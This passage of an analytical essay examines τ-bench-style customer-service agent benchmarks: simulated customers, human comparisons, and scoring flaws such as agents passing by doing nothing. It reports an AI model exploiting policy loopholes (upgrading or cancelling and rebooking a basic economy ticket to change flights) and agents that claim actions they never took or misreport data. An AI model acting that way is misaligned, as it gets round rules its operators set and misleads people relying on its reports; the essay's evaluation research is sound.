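Researchers who exclude the faulty tasks don't have to decide whether Raj Sanchez deserved a cancellation, but they lose nearly half the test, and scores from so few tasks are less certain. Excluding tasks may also change what the test measures. Tasks in which a customer pushes against an awkward rule are harder to write correctly than simple bookings, so they are presumably more likely to contain an error and be removed. Repairing the tasks keeps those situations in the benchmark but relies on the auditor's reading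 of the policy.

### Rules that few tasks challenge

Tasks with perfect answer keys can still leave most of the policy untested. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026), Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen of IBM Research measured how many of the airline's rules the corrected τ³-bench tasks challenge.

Koren and colleagues started from a list of separate rules in the airline policy, which a language model had helped to prepare and a person had reviewed. Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, acted as judges. For each of the 50 tasks, a judge read the policy and the customer's scenario and listed the rules that the customer's requests would violate. For example, a request to remove a passenger from an existing reservation violates the rule that the number of passengers can't change. They counted a rule as covered if at least three tasks violated it.

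By this measure, the tasks covered 31% of the rules when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge and 46% when GPT-5.4 was. Claude counted an average of 0.38 violations per task, which means at least 62% of the tasks contain no forbidden request. GPT-5.4 counted 0.60, which lowers that minimum to 40%.

The remaining rules can still play a part in the test, because an agent can get a rule wrong even when the customer asks for something allowed. For example, when a customer books a flight with five bags, the agent has to apply the baggage allowance correctly. Koren and colleagues looked for violations because nearly every task touches on most of the rules, so a count of relevant rules would be close to 100% for almost any benchmark. The threshold of three tasks is also fairly strict for a set of 50, since a rule that one or two tasks test thoroughly counts as uncovered.

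The judges may have missed some violations too. The τ³-bench tasks share one large database, and Koren and colleagues did not show the judges any of its records. Whether a customer may cancel a flight depends partly on those records, so a judge who sees only the request to cancel often can't tell whether it breaks a rule. The true coverage is therefore probably higher than reported, though it's unclear by how much.

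The human validation gives the method moderate support. One author rated 50 tasks on the same criteria as the judges. The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Tau ranged from 0.32 to 0.67 across ratings and judges, and from 0.55 to 0.67 for the number of violations. All 50 tasks came from a program that generates benchmarks automatically, and for those tasks the judges had seen the relevant database records. Nobody checked the judges' verdicts on the τ³-bench tasks in the same way.

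The judges also gave the τ³-bench tasks low marks for consistency. On a scale from 1 to 10, the expected behaviour's fit with the customer's scenario averaged 3.50 from one judge and 4.54 from the other. Its fit with the policy averaged 5.28 and 3.80. Koren and colleagues warn against taking these scores at face value. The τ³-bench annotations usually give only the outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation, and the judges deducted marks for omitting steps the policy requires, even when the outcome was correct. The coverage figures are unaffected because the judges looked for violations in the customer's scenario, not in the expected behaviour.

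The tasks that the strongest models generated contained between 1.5 and 2.3 violations each, several times as many as the τ³-bench tasks. They test an agent's knowledge of the rules more heavily, but they do not necessarily represent customer service better, since most people who contact an airline presumably want something it allows.

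## The simulated customer

A language model plays the customer, writing all of the customer's messages and determining when the conversation ends. If it omits one of the task's conditions or leaves too early, the agent can fail even a carefully written task that it was handling well.

### How a model plays the part

Before each customer message, a program sends the language model playing the customer its hidden instructions and the conversation so far. The model writes the next message, and the agent answers it. In the original τ-bench, Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 as the customer at a temperature of 1.0, which lets the wording vary from run to run. They ran the agents at a temperature of 0, so repeated trials of a task differ largely because the customer's wording changes.

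The model playing the customer ends the conversation by writing a stop marker. The program then scores the trial immediately, even if the agent was about to make a change.

For τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues added general guidelines that apply to every customer. The model must treat anything missing from its instructions as unknown, paraphrase instead of reciting, and wait for the agent to ask before giving details. It also has two more ways to end the conversation, one for when the agent transfers the customer to a human and one for when the instructions don't cover the situation.

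These rules can be hard to combine. One airline customer, Sophia Silva, wants to rebook a flight she took recently and bring a second passenger. She will pay up to 500 dollars, and will drop the second passenger and fly alone only if the price is higher. She will pay only with a single travel certificate. The model playing her has to withhold most of this at first, then still apply the right condition when the agent names a price many messages later.

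### How often the part goes wrong

Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. The annotators looked for customer messages that broke the guidelines or the instructions, misused a tool, or didn't follow naturally from the conversation. An error counted as critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
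|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations reviewed | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Errors of any kind | 47% | 40% | 16% |
| Critical errors | 13% | 12% | 6% |

Many of the simulated customer's errors in the airline and retail tasks were breaches of turn-taking rules, which agents could usually recover from. Most critical errors occurred when the customer forgot a condition in its instructions or ended the conversation too early. In one retail conversation, the agent asked for final confirmation, and the customer replied yes but included the stop marker in the same message, ending the conversation before the agent could modify the order. In an airline conversation, the customer's instructions were to ask for a human if the outbound flight was unavailable, but the customer let the agent look for other flights instead.

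In all eight telecom errors, the simulated customer ended the conversation with the transfer marker before the agent had made the transfer. This matters only if the answer key requires a transfer.

At these rates, a perfect agent would pass about 87% of airline trials, 88% of retail trials and 94% of telecom trials. The recent models in the XYEval baseline score around those limits, so newer simulated customers probably make fewer critical errors than GPT-4.1 did. The samples are also small. Telecom clearly had fewer errors overall than retail, but only three telecom conversations had critical errors, compared with six in retail.

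Yao and colleagues had earlier examined 40 retail trials that GPT-4o failed. They traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions and the other 36 to the agent. They acknowledge that the customer sometimes contributes to an agent's mistake, for example by accepting a recommended lamp without checking that it has the right features. But they argue that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that "the onus is on the agents to handle diverse users".

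That is a reasonable answer for the lamp, since many shoppers would make the same mistake. It doesn't work for the customer who agreed to a change and left, because in a real shop the agent could still make the change after the customer had closed the chat.

Newer models still break their instructions when playing the customer. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks. In 24.4% of the conversations that GPT-5.5 passed, the customer had broken at least one instruction. GPT-5.5's average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the customer, which is one reason published scores can differ.

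The simulated customers' most common fault was giving information too early. One telecom customer opened with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to ask for. Early disclosure changed the pass rate by only about 4 percentage points on average, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. Customers strayed from their goal much less often, but this lowered the pass rate by about 52 points.

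Early disclosure still makes the test less informative. In the trials it passed, GPT-5.5 asked fewer questions and made about one fewer tool call when the customer gave too much away. These passes counted the same as any others but showed less of the skill the conversation was meant to test. This evidence is limited because Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria for a faithful customer and judged whether each conversation met them, and only one person checked a sample.

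### Giving the customer tools

In the telecom domain, the customer has 30 tools for inspecting and changing a simulated phone. John Smith's "No Service" problem shows how dual control works behind the messages:

1. The agent asks Smith whether airplane mode is on and whether he sees any signal bars.
2. The model playing Smith calls a tool that reads the phone's network status.
3. A program returns the status as text, including that airplane mode is on, there is no signal and the SIM card is invalid.
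4. The model tells the agent that airplane mode is on and there are no bars. The agent sees this message but not the tool's output.
5. The agent asks Smith to switch airplane mode off. The model calls another tool, and the program updates the phone.
6. The tool's output still shows no signal. Smith reports this, and the agent has to look for a second fault.

The invalid SIM card was already in the output at step 3. The agent hadn't asked about it, and Smith didn't mention it, so the agent needed several more messages to find it.

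Barres and colleagues model the set-up as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*. Two players act on a shared world, and each sees only part of it. On each turn, one player either sends a message or makes a tool call. The world's state consists of the company's database, the phone's database and everything that has happened so far. A single reward at the end depends on that state.

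The tools constrain the simulated customer because the phone's condition no longer depends on what the model playing the customer remembers or invents. If airplane mode is on, every check shows that it is on until someone switches it off. The guidelines also forbid the customer to use a tool the agent hasn't asked for or to carry out several actions at once. Without these rules, a capable model might repair the phone without the agent's help.

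Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to this design. This is plausible, but the domains also differ in other ways. Smith wants a working phone, and his instructions have no chain of conditions about price and payment like the one in Silva's.

Jain and Sandhu's results also complicate the claim. All seven of their simulated customers followed their instructions least often in telecom, where 25% to 78% of conversations had no violation, compared with 65% to 93% in retail. One model wrote that it was switching off airplane mode but never called the tool, so the phone's settings didn't change. Tools keep the phone's state consistent, but the model still has to call them and report the results correctly.

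### What guiding a customer costs the agent

Barres and colleagues ran the telecom tasks with and without a customer. Without one, the agent controlled the phone itself and had a ticket describing the problem. GPT-4.1 passed 34% of the tasks with a customer, 18 percentage points fewer than without one. With a customer, o4-mini passed 42%, which was 25 points fewer than without one.

In Smith's case, the agent working alone read the whole network status, including the invalid SIM card, in one step. The ticket also stated what would count as a solution. The drop therefore includes the difficulty of finding out what is wrong as well as that of explaining what to do. The simulated customer's mistakes must also contribute, but a 6% rate of critical errors could account for only a small part of the drop.

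The agents had trouble working out the repair as well as guiding the customer through it. When Barres and colleagues kept the customer but gave the agents the full sequence of tool calls needed, both models did better, and o4-mini gained more. Working alone helped less on longer repairs, because the agents often failed those even without a customer.

The customer's persona also affected how well agents did. Barres and colleagues randomly gave some tasks an easy persona, a patient office administrator, and others a hard one, a retired librarian who gets flustered by technology. Agents generally did better with the administrator. When the customer had no persona, they did about as badly as with the librarian or worse.

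### Shoppers in four countries

These experiments compare one simulated set-up with another. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, January 2026) tested whether simulated customers give the same results as people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom played the customer in four of 18 retail tasks. GPT-4o was always the agent.

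First, they tested how much the choice of simulator matters. The same GPT-4o agent completed 67.0% of the 115 retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Success rates were in between when GPT-4o or Kimi-K2-Thinking played the customer. Each figure averages three runs, with standard deviations of up to 3.5 points, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing a customer, or it may have seen the public tasks in training.

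For the comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks of varying difficulty. They ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each number of passes from zero to five. They removed the customers' names and personality descriptions, and asked participants to behave naturally without inventing facts.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with participants in the United States, compared with 50.0% in the simulated runs. The average hides larger differences at particular levels of difficulty, which Seshadri and colleagues summarise with a *calibration error*:

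calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here, hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with the simulated customer, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. A value of zero means the two rates agree at every level. On tasks that never passed in simulation, the success rate with people in the United States was 30.8%, a gap of 30.8 points. On tasks that passed in 60% of the simulated runs, the rate with people was 39.0%, a gap of 21 points in the opposite direction. The weighted average gap over all six levels was 15.1 points.

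The simulation appears to underestimate success on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderate ones, but some of this may be an artefact. An agent that fails a task five times in a row may still have a reasonable chance of passing on the sixth, so a second batch of simulated runs would probably also score above 0% on the "hardest" tasks and below 100% on the "easiest".

Chance also inflates the measure because it counts every gap as positive. Most groups had about 40 participants, or roughly 27 conversations per difficulty level. With so few conversations, random variation alone would produce an average gap of seven or eight points.

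The clearest result was a difference by dialect. Success was 50.6% with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the difference remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between young adults in the four countries were small enough to be due to chance.

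The simulated average of 50.0% was almost exactly right for one group and more than ten points too high for the other. A benchmark with only the simulated customer would not have revealed the difference. The study can't isolate the cause because the groups differed in race as well as dialect. The agent may also have misunderstood some participants, while others may have interpreted their instructions differently.

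Changing the simulator's prompt had mixed effects. Telling the simulator to be less polite made it more like speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian and Kenyan participants, but less like speakers of Standard American English. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customer a typical name and a city from each country, the match improved for India and worsened for Kenya.

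### A comparison with 31 simulators

A later and larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026), had 451 people in the United States play the customer in all 165 of the original retail and airline tasks. Three different participants played each task, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Then 31 language models played the same customers.

People and models differed in four respects:

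- People wrote more bluntly. They used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and 15.3% of their messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 49.0%.
- People gave information in smaller pieces. In a task about an air purifier, a participant answered a request for identification with just a name and postcode and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three.
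- Expressions of doubt were more common with some models and rarer with others. GPT-4o sounded uncertain in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, while UserLM-8B, a model trained specifically to imitate users, did so in only 3.0%.
- When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to complain or repeat themselves. GPT-4o proposed a different approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

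The measures rely on word lists and text patterns, so they are approximate. The last measure also counts messages from the whole conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

Zhou and colleagues combined the comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they doubled the smaller of the human and simulated values, divided the result by the sum of the two values and multiplied by 100. The rates of short messages, 29.0% and 1.0%, give a score of about 7. The index averages the four behaviour scores with two others, one for how closely the agent's success rates match at each level of difficulty and one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

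| | People compared with each other | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| Sharing information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 |
| Match of success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Match of ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
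| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with one of the lowest, matched the human success rates as well as different groups of people matched each other. A simulator can evidently sound quite unlike a person and still produce similar pass rates. For a benchmark builder who needs only a realistic score, the row for success rates is therefore more useful than the index, which helps those who want realistic conversations.

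GPT-5.2 succeeded more often as an agent with most general-purpose simulators than with people. Its success rate was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with a simulated customer. It succeeded less often with models trained specifically to imitate users than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following the complicated instructions.

Asking the simulated customer to act more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it also expressed doubt roughly twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

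### The pass mark and people's own ratings

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked the participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants thought it had succeeded in 70.6% of the trials that the benchmark marked as failed, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the trials marked as passed. The association between the participants' judgments and the benchmark's, measured by Cramér's V from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.168. Ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance were also nearly the same for passed and failed trials.

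This doesn't show that the benchmark was wrong. A customer may be satisfied because the agent promised a refund that it never filed, or dissatisfied because the agent correctly refused a request, which earns a pass. These were also the uncorrected tasks, so some of the failing marks came from faulty answer keys. Whatever the reasons, the pass rate is a poor guide to customers' reported satisfaction.

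A language model's ratings can't fill that gap. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than the participants did, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of evaluations that combine simulated customers with language-model judges, also found that satisfaction scores were unrelated to whether the agent had completed the task.

A realistic-looking conversation does not guarantee realistic results. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a benchmark on complaints, people with at least two years of service work experience rated the simulated customers 4.12 out of 5 for realism. But each conversation can seem believable even if the whole set contains far too many polite customers.

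### Customers who stray from the script

Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite and make agents look more successful than they are with at least some people. Seshadri and colleagues found that people and GPT-4o wrote messages of similar length, but Zhou and colleagues found the simulators wordier than people. The average overestimate of agents' success was about five points for participants in the United States in Seshadri's study and as much as 14 points in Zhou's. Different agents, tasks and instructions to participants could explain these differences.

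Both studies also score the agent against an answer key that is correct only if the customer follows the script. A paid participant may skim the script, forget a condition or lose patience. If someone playing Mei Davis decides to keep the water bottle after all, the agent can do everything right and still fail the trial.

Seshadri and colleagues provide some evidence of how often this happens. They read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and decided who was responsible:

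| Responsible for the failure | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

A little over half of the conversations with people failed. Taken at face value, these shares mean that the participant alone caused the failure in about a third of all conversations with people, compared with about a fifth of those with simulated customers. The agent alone caused it in roughly 13% of conversations with people and 24% of those with simulated customers. The sample is small, but participants' straying seems more than enough to explain why average success was lower with people.

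Zhou and colleagues tried to limit the problem by having GPT-5 check whether each participant had played the role properly, and kept only the conversations that passed. To test this check, an author labelled 51 conversations by hand and judged 11 inadequate. GPT-5 caught nine of the 11. Since the gap remained after screening, careless role-play probably doesn't explain all of it. However, participants needed only reasonable effort to pass, so they could still miss a condition that the answer key depends on.

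Zhou and colleagues offer another explanation, that simulators create an "easy mode" by volunteering information and cooperating when the agent makes mistakes. Jain and Sandhu's results cast doubt on the first part of this explanation, because early disclosure had little effect on whether GPT-5.5 passed, though a weaker agent might benefit more. Simulators probably also raise the score because they retain their instructions better than people do.

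How much of this is a flaw in the human studies depends on the kind of mistake. Real customers don't have a script, so a change of mind is not an error, and the agent should follow it. But they also misread questions, give the wrong order number and forget some of what they wanted, and a good representative catches some of these problems. Researchers could separate changes of mind from real mistakes by scoring each human conversation against what the participant actually asked for. Neither study reports doing this.

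Replacing the simulator with people would create other problems. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes human role-play as slow, expensive and inconsistent, and recommends testing the simulated customer like any other measuring instrument before relying on it.

### Difficult customers

Another approach is to make the simulated customer difficult without changing the script. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated customers who ask for services the company doesn't offer, wander off topic, get angry at delays, or send fragments and half-finished messages. A separate program tracked which facts the customer had given and ensured the agent eventually received them all. Any drop in success should therefore come from the customer's behaviour rather than from missing information.

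They ran 157 τ-bench tasks four times with each kind of customer. The table shows the percentage of trials passed:

| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable requests | Off topic | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |
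| GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

Small talk lowered task success the most. Agents that had to respond to it were more likely to miss a necessary tool call, and customers complained if the agent ignored them. An angry customer hardly affected GPT-4.1-mini's success rate, but an impatient customer who also went off topic lowered it to 33.8%.

Part of the effect comes from a limit of 30 agent steps per trial. Apologies and small talk use up steps, and the weakest agent ran out of them more often. A real company might allow a longer conversation, but it would pay for the extra time. The models tested are older and mostly smaller, so the drops may differ in size for current leading agents.

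*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) has 580 tasks in ten domains and assigns each simulated customer an emotion, such as anxiety or exasperation. A trial fails if the customer becomes dissatisfied enough to leave before the agent has finished. With GLM-5.2 simulating the customer, the best agent passed 78.6% of trials and 66.5% of tasks in all three attempts. With an older Qwen3 model simulating the customer, the best results were 55.9% and 32.2%.

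These figures show that the simulated customer's patience can matter a great deal. In this benchmark, whether a second question comes across as careful or annoying depends on the model simulating the customer. The figures don't show how much a customer's emotion hurts an agent's performance, because they include no comparison with calm customers on the same tasks.

### Ranking agents with the same customer

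One could argue that simulated customers still rank agents fairly despite these faults, because every agent faces the same simulator and so the same faults, such as excessive politeness. Zhou and colleagues accept a version of this argument and consider simulators valuable for broad comparisons between models.

Shim and colleagues' results give it some support. The five agents finish in the same order in every column of the table, even though their scores change. But the gaps between them also change, with GPT-4.1-mini leading Qwen3-235B by 4.1 points with cooperative customers and 7.5 with impatient ones. A shift of that size could easily reverse the order of two agents only a couple of points apart.

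The argument also needs evidence that agents rank in the same order with people as with the simulator. Neither human study can provide it, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to see whether the ranking holds.

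## How a conversation is marked as pass or fail

When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program works out the mark. In the original τ-bench, Yao and colleagues defined the mark as the product of two checks:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor, r_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to the one in the answer key and 0 otherwise. The second, r_output, is 1 if every required piece of text appears in the agent's messages to the customer. There is no partial credit, so an agent that files Mei Davis's return correctly but quotes only one of the two figures scores 1 × 0 = 0.

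Despite its name, r_action depends only on the final state of the database. The agent can look things up in any order, and it still passes if it enters a wrong address and then corrects it.

The text check is cruder because the program only searches for strings. An agent fails if it tells Davis she would save "about 42 dollars", but it satisfies the check if it writes "you would not save 41.64 dollars". If the required text were a count of 10, a price of 100 dollars would also match.

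### The checks added in τ²-bench

Barres and colleagues kept both checks and added three more:

- A *status assertion* is a function that tests one condition in the final state, such as whether the customer's phone is connected.
- *Action matching* tests whether every tool call in the recorded solution occurs somewhere in the conversation.
- A *natural-language assertion* is a sentence about the conversation that has to be true, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue."

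Each task can use any subset of the five. The table compares Sierra's benchmarks with Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software.

| Domain | Sierra's benchmarks | Inspect Evals |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | Final database, required text | Required tool calls, required text |
| Airline | Final database, required text; a task can also list a natural-language assertion | Required tool calls, required text, natural-language goals that a model judges |
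| Telecom | Status assertions | Required tool calls, required text, final state |
| Banking | Final database | Final database for most tasks, required actions for the rest |

The descriptions differ most for telecom, perhaps partly because some telecom faults can't be fixed. According to *Tau3 Bench*, a third-party guide to the code, the agent has to transfer customers with these faults to a human, and the program checks for the transfer as well as the state of the phone. The differences seem to have little effect on scores, since GPT-5's results in retail, airline and telecom under Inspect Evals were all within one standard error of those on Sierra's leaderboard.

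An answer key can also list actions that don't count towards the mark. A separate setting, called the *reward basis* in Sierra's README, determines which checks count.

A status assertion covers only the condition it specifies. Suppose an agent restores John Smith's signal but also adds extra data to his account without being asked. The agent passes because his phone is connected. Comparing the whole database would expose the unwanted change, but it would also fail agents for differences that don't matter to the customer.

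### Passing by doing nothing

Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, and the agent should leave the database unchanged. An agent that never responds also leaves it unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, worked out how many of the original τ-bench tasks an agent could pass without doing the work:

| | Airline | Retail |
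|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 38% | 6% |
| Additional tasks passed by printing the whole database | 2% | 3.6% |
| Total | 40% | 9.6% |

In airline, doing nothing passes 19 of the 50 tasks. That beats the agent built on GPT-4o, which passed about 35%.

An example is the airline task in which Raj Sanchez claims that someone has already approved his cancellation. The τ²-bench version, which EvalScope's documentation reproduces, includes a note that the cancellation is not allowed and that he booked more than 24 hours ago. This suggests that his claim is a trap and that the Amazon audit was wrong to reward the cancellation.

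The answer key contains two look-ups, no required text, and the assertion "Agent should not approve the cancellation." Under the original formula, the program would mark a silent agent as follows:

1. The look-ups are read actions, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one.
2. The agent has changed nothing, so the databases match and r_action is 1.
3. The key requires no text, so r_output is also 1.
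4. The product is 1, and the agent passes.

The natural-language assertion doesn't catch an agent that writes nothing, because that agent hasn't approved anything. Action matching would fail the silent agent for skipping the look-ups, but it could also fail a competent agent that reached the right answer through different actions. A better assertion would require the agent to tell Sanchez that he can't cancel.

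Printing the database works in a few other tasks because the required text appears there word for word. A real agent would first have to retrieve the records through its tools, but most customers have only a few records. Neither trick works on Davis's task, because it needs a write action and the agent has to calculate the sum of 41.64.

Zhu and colleagues say these flaws inflate performance estimates by 38% and 40%. This is true of an agent that does nothing, but an ordinary agent's airline score isn't necessarily 38 points too high, because an agent that talks to Sanchez has to withstand his pressure. GPT-4o's total was below 38%, so it must have failed some of the tasks that a silent agent would pass, which means those tasks do test something.

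A pass on a task that requires no change can reflect either good judgment or inactivity. An airline agent that refuses every request would score 38%, because 19 of the 50 tasks require no change. An agent that scores 80% passes 40 tasks. If those include all 19 that require no change, it has passed only 21 of the other 31, or 68%. Developers could show this difference by reporting the two groups of tasks separately.

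Telecom largely avoids the problem. An agent that does nothing fails because the phone stays broken or, when the fault has no fix, because the agent never transfers the customer. An agent that transferred every customer would still pass the tasks where the fault has no fix.

Sierra does not appear to have changed how τ³-bench marks refusals. Its announcement mentions tighter evaluation criteria, and the README lists the kinds of task it fixed, but neither mentions agents passing by doing nothing. The share of tasks that can be passed this way has probably changed a little, because Sierra based many of its fixes on the Amazon audit. In that audit, Cuadron and colleagues added a booking or a flight change to some airline answer keys that had contained no write action, and removed the only write action from another.

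### Breaches that leave the right database

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass is necessary but not sufficient for a successful conversation. If an agent files Davis's return before she says yes, the database ends up the same as if it had waited. The agent can also pass after skipping the identity check or inventing a rule about how long returns take. The retail policy forbids subjective recommendations, but praising the office chair doesn't change the agent's mark.

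An agent that violates a policy loses the mark only if the violation changes the final database or leaves out required text. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) incorrectly states that an agent that violates any policy receives zero reward, even if it fulfils the customer's request.

To find out how often agents pass despite such violations, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each retail and airline task. GPT-5 then judged the full conversations, with the policy and the answer key in front of it. A pass counted as clean only if the agent met six conditions:

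| Condition | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Follow the company's rules when acting |
| Policy faithfulness | Describe those rules correctly |
| Execution consistency | Claim only actions that it had carried out |
| Data faithfulness | Report prices, dates and other records accurately |
| Intent adherence | Respect what the customer asked for |
| Question fulfilment | Answer every direct question or explain why not |

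Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of the passes failed at least one condition. Cao and colleagues call these passes "corrupt successes". When they excluded them, the share of tasks that an agent passed in all four trials fell from 18–58% to 2–24%, and the ranking of the models changed.

"Corrupt" is a strong word for some of these conversations. It applies equally to an agent that handles a refund properly but ignores a question about delivery, which fails the sixth condition, and to one that claims to have filed a refund it never made. The result shows that clean passes are much less common than passes overall, but not how many violations would matter to a company or its customers. The judge found no lapses in tone, no exposed personal data and no references to the wrong customer's account.

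The kinds of violation differed between models. Most of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations (78%) involved breaking or misdescribing the policy, whereas Mistral-Large-3 mainly misreported rules or data. GPT-5's errors were more spread out across types. A developer could act on these differences but can't see them from the pass rate alone.

A bug in the banking code could also hide an agent's omission. According to Inspect Evals, the original program silently failed to save one type of report about interest discrepancies. Its maintainers fixed this and concluded that scoring was unaffected, because the same code builds both the expected and the actual database. That is true for agents that file the report. But an agent that never filed it would still match the expected database under the original code, and would fail under the repaired code. A task that also checked whether the agent tried to file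 the report would catch the omission in both versions.

### Valid outcomes that fail

Requiring an exact match with a single expected database fails any agent that reaches a different acceptable outcome. In one airline task, a customer books a flight for a passenger named Ivan Smith, and the original answer key includes no checked bags. Cuadron and colleagues point out that adding three free bags would also have complied with the policy. An agent that added them would fail because one number in the reservation would differ from the key, even though the price and payments would be the same.

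Accepting both outcomes solves this case. Deciding what to accept is harder when an agent follows every written rule but still gets the customer something the company may have meant to prevent.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a test case in which a customer with a basic economy ticket wants different flights. The airline doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, and the correct response in the answer key is to refuse. But the policy lets customers change cabin, and it permits flight changes in the higher cabins. Opus 4.5 therefore upgraded the ticket first and then changed the flights, which the benchmark marked as a failure.

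Anthropic's accounts of this are not entirely consistent. Its announcement describes the solution as "insightful (and legitimate)", as quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025). The system card, Anthropic's report on the model's testing, describes it as exploiting a loophole. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the model also used a second loophole, cancelling a booking and making a new one on the grounds that this was not a modification. Anthropic saw the behaviour in several versions of the model during testing, though it had not told the model to look for workarounds. It wrote that the behaviour "appeared to be driven by empathy for users in difficult circumstances."

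There is a good case that the upgrade counts as customer service. The customer pays the difference in fare, and the airline sells a more flexible ticket at its normal price. Each step is allowed, and a helpful human representative might well suggest it. Cuadron and colleagues seem to have taken this view in their corrected airline tasks. They accept two ways of moving a customer with a basic economy ticket to a nonstop flight, and in their summary of the policy, the agent upgrades the ticket first.

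Upgrading a ticket to change its flights could be called evasion, because the airline presumably sells basic economy cheaply on the basis that those customers can't change their flights. The system card notes that the model could downgrade the ticket again afterwards. The customer would then have a basic economy ticket with different flights, which the rule forbids. It is hard to see that version as anything but a way around the rule, while an upgrade that the customer keeps seems legitimate.

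Anthropic also found that the model stopped using the workaround when the policy stated explicitly that it was meant to prevent every route to a modification. This suggests the model was trying to follow the rules as written. A company might still worry, because it can't anticipate every combination of rules an agent might find. When Mowshowitz asked several models the question, Opus's answer leaned towards helping the customer, while the answers from Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 favoured the airline.

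The database comparison can't take any of this into account. Opus 4.5 got a zero, the same score an agent would have got if it had broken the policy and simply changed the basic economy flights, which the airline's tools would have allowed.

### What the failures consist of

A failing mark doesn't show what went wrong, so researchers have to read the conversations or analyse the logs. In 2024 Yao and colleagues sorted by cause the 36 retail failures they blamed on GPT-4o. In a little over half, the agent used a wrong detail in a tool call or gave the customer wrong information. In about a quarter, it made the wrong decision under the policy, and in about a fifth, it handled only part of a request. These shares are approximate because they come from only 36 cases, and the model is now more than two years old.

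In a much larger set of trials, Cuadron and colleagues counted the write actions in each trial and compared the total with the number in the answer key. If the key had two writes, an agent that made either one or three had a difference of one. They did the same for read actions and then used logistic regression to estimate how each difference was related to success.

The results are *odds ratios*. The odds of success are the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing. An odds ratio of 0.04 means each additional mismatch multiplies those odds by 0.04. If an agent had an 80% chance of passing with no mismatch, its odds would be 4 to 1. One mismatch would reduce them to 0.16 to 1, or about a 14% chance of passing.

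| | Retail, writes | Retail, reads | Airline, writes | Airline, reads |
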